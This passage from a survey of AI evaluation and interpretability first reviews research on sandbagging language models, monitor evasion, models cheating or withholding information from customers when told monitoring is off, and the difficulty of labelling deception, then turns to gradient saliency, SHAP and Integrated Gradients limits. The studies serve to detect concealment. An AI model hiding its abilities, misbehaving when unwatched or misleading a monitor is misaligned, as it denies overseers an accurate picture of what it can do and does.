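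Mahran's theory goes further beyond the truism by specifying when an imitation is available and showing that suspecting examinees because they perform poorly singles out the wrong ones. It also implies that no amount of effort on harder questions and better prompts will expose a model that keeps up an exact imitation.

However, the theory shows only that a suitable way of replying exists. A real model must be able to compute those replies and predict how the weaker agent would behave, including its mistakes. In an experiment that Mahran cites, a monitor read the written reasoning of models that had successfully sandbagged. It caught most of these attempts, missing 2–6% when the models didn't know about the monitor and 16–36% when they did.

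### Tests that alter the model

Both theorems concern a model that stays the same throughout the test. An evaluator who can alter the model may be able to disable the concealment while leaving the hidden ability intact.

One way to test whether a model is underperforming is to add random noise to its weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, so a large improvement suggests that the model was performing below its ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tried 100 strengths of noise with five random draws. They calculated an improvement ratio, the best accuracy with noise divided by the accuracy without it.

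Across the models and benchmarks tested, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models working normally and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging ones. The ratio uses the best of many runs, so luck alone pushes it slightly above 1. A classifier based on the ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training data.

Most of the sandbagging models were told to underperform, but Mistral Large received only a note that gave it a reason to underperform. Its ratio was 1.515, compared with 1.075 when the note gave it a reason to do well. Mahran points out that this result rests on one model and 30 arithmetic problems.

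The largest ratios may also overstate how much ability the noise recovered. A ratio of 10.3 means that the model's accuracy without noise was below 10%, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. If a model answers wrongly on purpose, noise that only scrambles its answers will raise its score. Mahran proposes checking whether the noisy model gives the same answers it gives when it has no reason to hide its ability. Tice and colleagues did not test this.

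The method worked much less well on models built to be harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where their models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but too small and inconsistent for an evaluator to rely on.

Those models came from a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on some tests and three that were honest. A password restored each sandbagger's full performance, so the organisers knew the right answers. A blue team had to find the sandbaggers.

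In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and ran classifiers on the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while calling all five honest would have been correct for three.

The blue team reported being confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, because its mistakes resembled those of a real weaker model. The activation classifiers pointed to deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them.

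The blue team rated each of the honest models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. One of them, Yew, was a weak model padded with layers that did nothing, and the team already had the original as a trusted reference. Because the team expected more from a model of Yew's size, it put the probability of sandbagging at 95%. Mahran describes this mistake, in which an evaluator takes honest weakness for concealment. The scoring rules may have inflated the estimate, since the team needed at least 90% confidence in a sandbagger to win.

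In the second round, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It took one correct worked answer from a test, trained a model on it repeatedly and measured the change in the model's score. Cedar improved so much on so many tests that the team raised its estimate for that model from 25% to 96%. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time to train on those. Later analysis showed that a single demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The gain from the demonstration would therefore have overstated the amount of sandbagging.

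Honest models also improved. One gained ten points on graduate-level science questions, and the trusted reference model gained ten on a reasoning benchmark, so a higher score couldn't show whether a model had been sandbagging.

An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to settle that question. Training on one demonstration fully restored both sandbaggers' performance on the tests where they had underperformed. But the demonstration had to come from the right task. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score, and training the sandbaggers to answer harmful requests did not improve either one's performance. Producing a correct demonstration may be infeasible for open-ended work such as research.

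Taylor and colleagues also warn that sandbagging unlocked by a password may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. Both of their sandbaggers in the main contest came from the same base model. With so few models and a single blue team, they could not estimate any method's error rate.

### Changing what a model believes about the test

Some models may behave well in tests because they believe someone is watching. Instead of disguising their tests, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, told models that monitoring was off, then fine-tuned them on invented documents that made the claim more credible. They measured each model's oversight gap, which is how much more often it misbehaves when told that monitoring is off than when monitoring appears to be on.

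In one test, the model Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant with instructions to pursue sales secretly. When told that monitoring was off, it withheld damaging information from a customer in 11% of runs before the fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. In coding tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 cheated in 16% of runs before the fine-tuning and 58% afterwards. When told that monitoring was on, it never cheated in 100 attempts.

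In every run of the 2026 sales test, Kimi identified the scenario as a test in its written reasoning. Haroen and colleagues had made the scenario easy to recognise and had told the model to expect tests, so this rate is weak evidence of evaluation awareness in ordinary evaluations.

In the coding tasks, the share of runs in which DeepSeek's reasoning accepted the claim that monitoring was off rose from 48% before the fine-tuning to 84% after it. For Kimi, on a different set of coding tasks, the share rose from 45% to 98%. These figures come from what the models wrote, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

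The fine-tuning sometimes changed more than the intended belief. On those coding tasks, Kimi's rate of cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32%. Finding nothing with this method doesn't show that a model is honest, because training on the invented documents may have failed to instill the belief.

Before instructing models to hide anything, Haroen and colleagues tested 13 models with publicly available weights to see whether any already did. None reliably concealed a goal when they appeared to be under oversight. The models either declined to misbehave or misbehaved while acknowledging the test. This is some evidence that such models don't yet closely imitate good behaviour on their own, though such a search could miss a model that hid its goal well enough.

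### No agreed examples of deception

In the auditing game, a password settled which models were hiding an ability. Deception has no comparable test, because it depends on what a system believes and intends. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To measure a detector's error rate, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They argue that such examples are lacking.

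Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The transcripts alone are not enough to tell whether the model planned to mislead the monitor or just acquired a habit of harsher wording.

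The model may also be role-playing. MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that they were, and described its rigid posture and steady voice. The answer is dishonest under MASK's rules, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The models that Haroen and colleagues instructed to hide a goal may have been role-playing too.

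A prompt can even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get the model to drop the claim. In MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always gave its real identity when asked to stop role-playing. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was not lying when it said so.

All these cases share a problem of inference. People can often work out what an animal believes from what it does because they have a good idea of what it wants. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. In an ordinary conversation, its only actions are its words, so observers have no other behaviour to compare those words with.

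Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is a detector that looks for statements the model believes to be false, whatever the model's motive. But researchers would still need to know what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts as falsehood.

Researchers could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which is usually clear when it states an intention to deceive. But deception the model doesn't write down would then count as honesty, and a detector trained on such labels might learn only to recognise the written statements. Researchers could also train a known belief into a model and look for cases where it contradicts that belief. But they would first have to check that the model holds the belief, which brings back the original difficulty.

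Models that carry out tasks with tools offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict their statements. But real misbehaviour of this kind also has many possible explanations, and much of it may be reflexive. A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but without confirmed examples of strategic deception, nobody could demonstrate it convincingly enough to justify a step as serious as halting a deployment.

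## Input gradients as explanations

An evaluator with white-box access can try to find out which parts of an input produced a model's answer. A feature attribution scores each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it mattered to the output. The simplest attribution for a neural network is the input gradient, which scores each feature by the rate at which an output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes all these scores.

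In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used input gradients to draw saliency maps for image classifiers, with the brightest pixels being those with the largest gradients. The bright areas tended to match what people considered important in the picture, so researchers read the maps as showing what the classifier relied on. This reading is correct for a linear score. For example, the score 3a + b has gradient (3, 1), and a change in a affects it three times as much as an equal change in b.

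### The same function added to every logit

A classifier's last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the first class has probability e<sup>2</sup>/(e<sup>2</sup> + 1), or about 0.88. Many saliency methods use the gradient of a single logit, usually that of the predicted class, rather than the gradient of its probability.

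Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that a model's logit gradients can change while its output probabilities stay the same, which is a problem for using those gradients as explanations. Adding the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax by e<sup>g(x)</sup>. This factor cancels in the division, so the probabilities are unchanged on every input. But the gradient of each logit shifts by the gradient of g, and g can be any smooth function.

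Take a classifier with two features, a and b, and logits (2a, 0), then add 5b to both logits:

| | Original | With 5b added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2a and 0 | 2a + 5b and 5b |
| Probability of the first class at a = 1, b = 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the first logit | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Gradient of the first logit minus the second | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient of the first probability at a = 1, b = 1 | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

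The gradient of the first logit now ranks b above a, though the output still ignores b.

The same trick produces two classifiers that use different features but have the same first-logit gradient. A classifier with logits (2a, 2a − 2b) depends only on b, because the difference between its logits is 2b. Yet its first logit has gradient (2, 0), as in the original classifier, which depends only on a. Someone who sees only that gradient can't tell whether the classifier uses a or b.

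So no method based only on the gradient of one logit can correctly describe, for every network, how the probabilities depend on the input. The gradient still correctly describes how the logit itself changes with the input. The argument doesn't apply to gradients of probabilities, of the difference between two logits, or of the usual training loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability), because g cancels out of all three. It also doesn't apply to a two-class network with a single logit, because that logit already measures one class against the other.

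Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a function into VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations at the top left corner of a late layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. They ran Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to draw a coarse heatmap. Heatmaps based on a single logit moved from a soccer ball in one picture and a dog in another to the top left corner, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not move. Further training wouldn't remove the addition, since it has no effect on the loss, but an evaluator could find it by comparing the two kinds of heatmap.

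The obvious repair is to explain one class against another. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) does this for a relative of Grad-CAM. Switching to probabilities also works, but their gradients almost vanish when the network is confident. In the example above, at a = 5, the gradient of the first probability is about (0.00009, 0), while the gradient of the logit difference is still (2, 0). *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem when tracing a language model's outputs to its training data, and finds that log-odds avoid it.

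A gradient that is unaffected by a shared shift can still be unreliable in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a fine ripple to the loss can change its slope a great deal while barely changing its value. For example, adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. Two classifiers that are almost equally good on every input can therefore have very different loss gradients.

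### Why trained networks have structured gradients

The logit gradients of ordinary networks look much like the objects in the pictures, which is puzzling if logit gradients can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation starts from the fact that a classifier's logits also define a probability distribution over images. If we take e raised to the logit of class i as proportional to the joint probability of image x and class i, Bayes' rule gives back the softmax probabilities. On this reading, the gradient of a logit is the direction in which the image becomes more typical of the class.

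Adding g(x) to every logit leaves the predicted class probabilities unchanged but changes the probability density that the logits imply for the image itself. Training a classifier only requires the class probabilities to be right. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that the implied density also ends up roughly right in practice, so that the gradients reflect what real images of each class look like.

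To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version added score matching, a training objective that pulls the implied distribution towards the real one. Another added an objective that pushes it away, and a third added only a penalty on large gradients. They then started from random inputs, followed each network's gradients to raise the logit of a chosen class, and checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised the result.

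| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The gradients also differed in how well they identified unimportant pixels. When Srinivas and Fleuret deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients, accuracy fell least with the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks and most with the reversed one. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks even identified the pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. That makes sense if useful gradients describe the images more than they describe the particular classifier.

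The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, though. Score matching also makes a network smoother, and the best generated images came from the gradient penalty, which doesn't target the distribution of images. Srinivas and Fleuret call the match with real images a possible cause, and leave open why ordinary training would produce it. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or at least use them only on networks trained in one of the two helpful ways.

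### Do the largest gradients mark the features that matter?

The shift argument proves that a misleading gradient is possible, but whether ordinary training produces one is an empirical question. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) investigates this question by testing the assumption that features with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction.

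The DiffROAR test ranks the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients in a trained network. It then makes two copies of the dataset, one with only the top k% of pixels in each image and one with only the bottom k%, and sets all other pixels to zero. A new network of the same design trains on each copy. The score is the accuracy of the network trained on the top pixels minus the accuracy of the one trained on the bottom pixels, so a random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining is necessary because the original network was not trained on images with most of their pixels missing, and might fail on them for that reason alone.

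Shah and colleagues used four datasets: SVHN (house numbers), Fashion MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet-10 (larger photographs in ten broad classes). With ordinary training, the gradients did better than random on SVHN and no better than random on Fashion MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the score was negative whenever the copies kept less than about 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

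Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to make it fail, reversed this. These networks' gradients scored above zero on all four datasets, and larger alterations during training gave higher scores. In three other network designs, with 20% of pixels kept, gradients scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

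A hidden g(x) can't be the whole explanation, because Shah and colleagues found the same failure with loss gradients, from which g cancels. But DiffROAR assumes that the new networks use the same features as the original, which nobody can check on real photographs. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant features are known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern unrelated to the class.

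Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking the uninformative block almost never changed their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" for gradients that highlight where the digit appears in other images as well as where it appears in the current one. Five other attribution methods showed the same leakage, including Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input. Adversarially trained networks did not show this leakage.

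Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. In its simplest version, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the class, and the other nine are zero. The network has a single hidden layer of unlimited width. An earlier result shows that if training such a network converges, it reaches a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. Shah and colleagues proved that one such classifier has loss gradients of equal, nonzero size at all five positions that could hold the signal, and zero at the other five. The gradient is therefore as large at four positions that hold zeros as it is at the position with the signal.

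The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but others may have the same margin, and it doesn't prove that training picks this one. Experiments support the theorem. Networks with 10,000 hidden units classified every input correctly and had equal gradients at the five positions. With adversarial training, the gradients of networks with the same design highlighted the right position.

Whether leakage is an error depends on what someone wants to know. A classifier could solve this task by adding the first five numbers and checking the sign. Changing any of the five would then change the sum, so the gradient correctly weights them equally. More generally, plain gradients provably predict the effect of a small enough change, but here they fail to show where this input's information was. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a user who sees the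 uninformative block highlighted will probably conclude that the classifier relied on it.

### The randomisation checks of 2018

Before either of these proofs, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to screen attribution methods by experiment. Their first check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. If the saliency map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Their second check trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of one trained on the true labels.

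Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. It discards negative values during backpropagation and gives much cleaner pictures, but its maps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, but whether each pixel counted for or against the class no longer bore any relation to the original map.

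These checks reject a method whose map stays the same when the classifier changes. They don't test for the fault Srinivas and Fleuret found, in which a shift changes the map but not the classifier. A single-logit gradient passes the checks and still has this fault. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, accordingly treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

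A failed check also needs careful interpretation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still applies the layer-by-layer test but omits one of the original measures of similarity between maps, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that such scores can stay high because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation.

### Gradients in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so adding the same shift to all its logits also leaves its predictions unchanged. Not all recent methods account for this. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces a method that still uses the gradient of the next token's logit. *DeltaTrace* (2026) can instead explain the token's log probability, where the shift cancels out.

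*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. The Semantic Scope measures how strongly each input token affects one logit. The Fisher Scope measures how strongly each input token affects the model's final hidden state along the direction that most changes the distribution over next tokens. A shift shared by all logits does not change that distribution, so it does not affect the Fisher Scope.

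They tested the methods on six models of one to four billion weights, using English passages and German-to-English translation. They deleted the 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The best of their methods significantly beat the best older one in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the single-logit version was rarely far behind. For Llama-3.2 1B on the English passages, the combined scores were −1.32 for the Fisher Scope, −1.30 for the Semantic Scope and −0.26 for random deletion, where lower is better. If ordinary training regularly hid a large misleading g in the logits, single-logit gradients should have done much worse. However, the models had to process inputs with tokens blanked out, a weakness that DiffROAR avoids by retraining.

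Other researchers use gradients to propose an explanation, then check it by changing the model's internals. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work back from a language model's output logits to its internal features, then suppress those features to see whether the output changes as predicted. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, build the intervention into the attribution. They score each internal component, keep a random number of the highest-scoring ones and replace the rest with their values from a contrasting prompt. They then adjust the scores so that the model still prefers the original answer, measured by a difference between two logits.

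The first step of this training amounts to a standard gradient attribution, and later steps correct it based on the interventions' effects. On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. These scores can overstate success, because the logit difference has no upper limit and a selection of components can produce a larger difference than the full model does. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure of how often the model still ranks the right answer higher, and their method did well on that too. They also used a version of it to find which weight changes made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse requests. Restoring 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning removed the refusals while keeping the model's other abilities.

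## Attributions that must add up: SHAP and Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes how a network responds to a tiny change in its input. A person refused a loan may instead want to know why the model scored them lower than other applicants. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, start from this kind of comparison. They take the difference between the model's output on the example and its average output on a baseline, which is one reference input or a collection of them, and divide that difference among the features.

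An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for the baseline. If a loan model gives an applicant 0.7 and the average applicant 0.4, the scores must total 0.3, perhaps 0.25 for income, 0.10 for length of employment and −0.05 for debt. An attribution is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores. The plain gradient is linear but not complete.

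### How the two methods divide the difference

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a group. Here the members are the features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep the example's values and the rest take values from the baseline. With d features, the score of feature j is

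φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The weights amount to an average over orderings. Start from the baseline, switch the features to the example's values one at a time, and record how much the output changes when j's turn comes. The average of that change over all possible orders is j's score.

Interventional SHAP draws the remaining features' baseline values without regard to the features already fixed, while observational SHAP draws them only from cases that share the fixed values. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note that people mainly use the interventional version because it is much simpler to estimate. Even with this version, 20 features give 2<sup>20</sup> sets, so software usually samples them. *Local Additive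 Feature Attribution* warns that sampling noise can make the estimates lose some properties of exact Shapley values.

Integrated Gradients, also from 2017, moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the example x and averages the gradient along the way:

φ<sub>j</sub> = (x<sub>j</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂f/∂x<sub>j</sub>(b + t(x − b)) dt.

Suppose the model multiplies two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the example is (1, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. SHAP switches the features from 0 to 1 one at a time. The first switch changes nothing and the second adds 1, so each feature gets ½ when averaged over the two orders. Integrated Gradients moves both features together along the straight line from the baseline to the example. At a fraction t of the way, both features equal t. The gradient for each feature is the value of the other, so it is also t, and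 its average along the line is again ½. The two methods can disagree on more complicated models, but both are complete and linear.

### Why the properties inspired confidence

The main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates it, Shapley's rule is the only one with four properties: completeness, equal scores for features that contribute equally, a score of zero for features that contribute nothing, and additivity (linearity for sums). Lundberg and Lee proved their own version, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) sets out. Their version requires completeness, a zero score for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's score must not fall.

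Their formula, as they wrote it, has a slip in how it handles missing features. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a model with three features, one of them missing, for which the formula yields scores that total 1 when they should total 2. The slip does not affect Shapley's own rule.

Dozens of methods produce plausible pictures, so a user could reasonably prefer the only one that satisfies a list of sensible requirements. SHAP also gives the right answer for linear models, where people can check it. The score of feature i is β<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>), the feature's coefficient times its distance from its average, so anyone who knows the average can recover the coefficient. But the requirements only govern what the scores add up to and how the scores of different models relate. They don't cover how the output changes when someone changes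 a feature, which is often what the user wants to know.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Suppose a model has a single feature, with baseline 0 and example value 1. Model f returns the feature itself, so f(t) = t. Model g rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1.5 at t = 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 1 at t = 1 and keeps falling beyond that. The slope of g is 3 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second, which averages to 1, so Integrated Gradients gives both models a score of 1. SHAP also gives both a score of 1, because each model outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example. But increasing the feature slightly above 1 raises the output of f and lowers the output of g, so an applicant who took the positive score as advice to increase the feature would do well under f and badly under g.

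Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a class-level result. A user wants to know whether a model has some behaviour near an example, such as an output that rises with income, and decides by a rule that sees only the attribution scores. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when the model has the behaviour, and its specificity is the probability that it answers no when the model lacks it. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models in the class. Their Theorem 3.3 proves that for any complete and linear attribution,

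specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the scores and answered yes at random 90% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1, which already reaches this limit, so in the worst case no rule for interpreting the scores does better than random guessing.

For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the proof builds an indistinguishable pair by fixing the model's behaviour near the example and adjusting it far away.

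1. Take a model A that has the behaviour and a model B that lacks it, and note how far apart their scores are for each feature.
2. For each feature, add to B a function of that feature alone. The function is zero near the example's value, and its average over the baseline is minus the gap between A's score and B's.
3. By linearity, B's new scores are its old ones plus the scores of the added functions.
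4. By completeness, each added function contributes its value at the example, which is zero, minus its baseline average. That is exactly the gap, and it all goes to the one feature the function depends on.
5. B now has the same scores as A, but near the example it behaves as it did before.

The model g is a modified version of 2 − t, which decreases everywhere and has a score of −1. Lowering the output at the baseline by 2 raises the score to 1, the same as f's. The change shrinks to zero by t = 0.5.

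The theorem has to assume two things for the construction to work. First, the class of models must be rich enough to contain the altered B. Bilodeau and colleagues call the required richness moderate, and neural networks easily have it. Second, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, because otherwise there is nowhere to alter B.

Step 4 also assumes that a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero, as it does in both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Without this assumption, the argument doesn't defeat every complete and linear method. For example, a method could score the first of two features by its gradient and give the second whatever score makes the total correct. This method is complete and linear, and its first score gives the slope exactly.

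Bilodeau and colleagues prove the impossibility result for interventional SHAP and leave observational SHAP to future work. But the two versions give identical scores if the features are independent in the baseline, so the result can fail for observational SHAP only when features are correlated.

Scores can also mislead about ordinary models. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> and a person with x<sub>2</sub> = 4. At that point, raising x<sub>2</sub> lowers the output at a rate of 8. If other people's values of x<sub>2</sub> are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> is 13, and the SHAP score for x<sub>2</sub> is −16 + 13 = −3. If the comparison group's values are instead spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the score is +12, even though the model and the person are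 the same.

### How often the scores mislead

To test the methods on trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested twenty examples. They set two tasks. In the recourse task, the user wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better outcome. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the network responds to a feature it should ignore. Turning a score into an answer requires a threshold, so they tried forty and measured how much specificity fell as sensitivity rose.

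On some of the datasets, the popular methods did little better than random guessing. The pattern differed between tabular data and images, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. These experiments matter more in practice than the theorem, because nobody built the networks to deceive. But the experiments cover only two tasks, and a method that fails at recourse may still be useful for something else.

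Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result. For a simple family of models, the sign of the score is wrong about the local effect between 25% and 50% of the time. The proof assumes that the baseline mean is zero but does not list this as a condition.

A line with one bend illustrates such figures. Suppose the baseline is 0, the example is 1, and the slopes on either side of the bend are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The score is the total change from 0 to 1, while the local effect is the slope after the bend. The two have opposite signs about 10% of the time if the bend is at 0.25, 25% if it is at 0.5, and about 46% if it is at 0.9, approaching 50% as the bend nears the example. The error rate therefore depends on how much of the path from the baseline resembles the model's behaviour at the example. In a trained network the slopes at different points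 are presumably related, which would make errors rarer than in this toy case, but how much rarer would have to be measured.

### The ways out in the paper

Bilodeau and colleagues name several cases in which the conclusion fails, including linear models, where behaviour far from the example can't differ from behaviour nearby. Even there, users can't tell from the sign of a score alone whether increasing the feature would raise the output. If the coefficient of income is 2 and an applicant's income is 0.3 below average, the score is −0.6, though a higher income would raise the output. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) quotes published business research that makes this mistake by treating a positive SHAP value as a sign that the variable promotes the outcome.

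Another option is to use the plain gradient when the question concerns very small changes. The gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and for the model g it gives the correct answer of −1. How small the change must be depends on how quickly the slope varies, which the gradient alone doesn't show.

The most general solution is to define the task and then query the model directly. To learn whether raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 would help, a user can run both models at 1.1. The outputs, 1.1 for f and 0.9 for g, answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for repeated queries of this kind and conclude that such queries can outperform many attribution methods that are more elaborate. The number of queries needed depends on how common the behaviour is near the example, since random queries can miss a rare behaviour just as random tests can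 miss a rare trigger.

This remedy requires no more access to the model than SHAP, which also runs it on altered inputs. The remedy chooses those inputs to address the user's question, so it only works if the user has one. People often turn to attribution because they don't know what to ask, and they have no replacement for the tool that the theorem rules out.

### What Shapley scores can still support

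A defender of SHAP can fairly reply that it was built to describe predictions, and that the theorem shows a mistake by users who expect advice from it. The score of 1 for g is a correct description, because the feature accounts for the whole rise from the baseline to the example. This reply is sound for one feature, but with several the meaning of the description is less clear. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when exactly one of two switches is on. Its output is 0 both at the baseline, where both are off, and in the example, where both are on. SHAP gives each switch a score of 0, the average of +1 and −1, although flipping either one would change the output. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes this cancellation as a general weakness of SHAP scores for single predictions.

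Günther and colleagues set a less demanding test than Bilodeau and colleagues did. They ask whether a user can learn anything at all from the scores about the model's other outputs. They start with a class of models the user considers possible, keep those that match the known prediction at the example, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step reduces the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels.

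For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP never passes. Its scores depend only on the average output and on outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with the example. When features vary continuously, a random data point almost never shares one. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of random data points using leaves small enough to avoid the points that affect the scores, and still have any required average output. The trees that match the explanation can therefore fit random labels as well as the whole class can.

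Surprisingly, the same is true of additive models whose parts are deep trees. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to these models exactly, but the contribution at one value of a feature implies nothing about the contribution at the next value. If the depth of the trees is limited, SHAP becomes informative once the sample is large enough. Because even a slight reduction in complexity counts as informative, the negative results are much stronger than the positive one.

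Ruling out erratic models may not prevent misleading SHAP scores either. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) reports that misleading scores persist for regression models whose rate of change has a fixed limit, and for differentiable ones. The slope of g never exceeds 3 in absolute value, so a limit of 3 would not exclude g.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a guarantee that each score stays within a stated tolerance throughout a region around the example. Completeness helps here because the scores always add up to the output minus a constant, so the output can't differ from its value at the example by more than the sum of the tolerances anywhere in the region. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.01 each, that limit is 0.1. A user would learn that small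 changes have small effects, but not whether they help or hurt. Establishing the guarantee also takes knowledge of the model that the scores don't contain.

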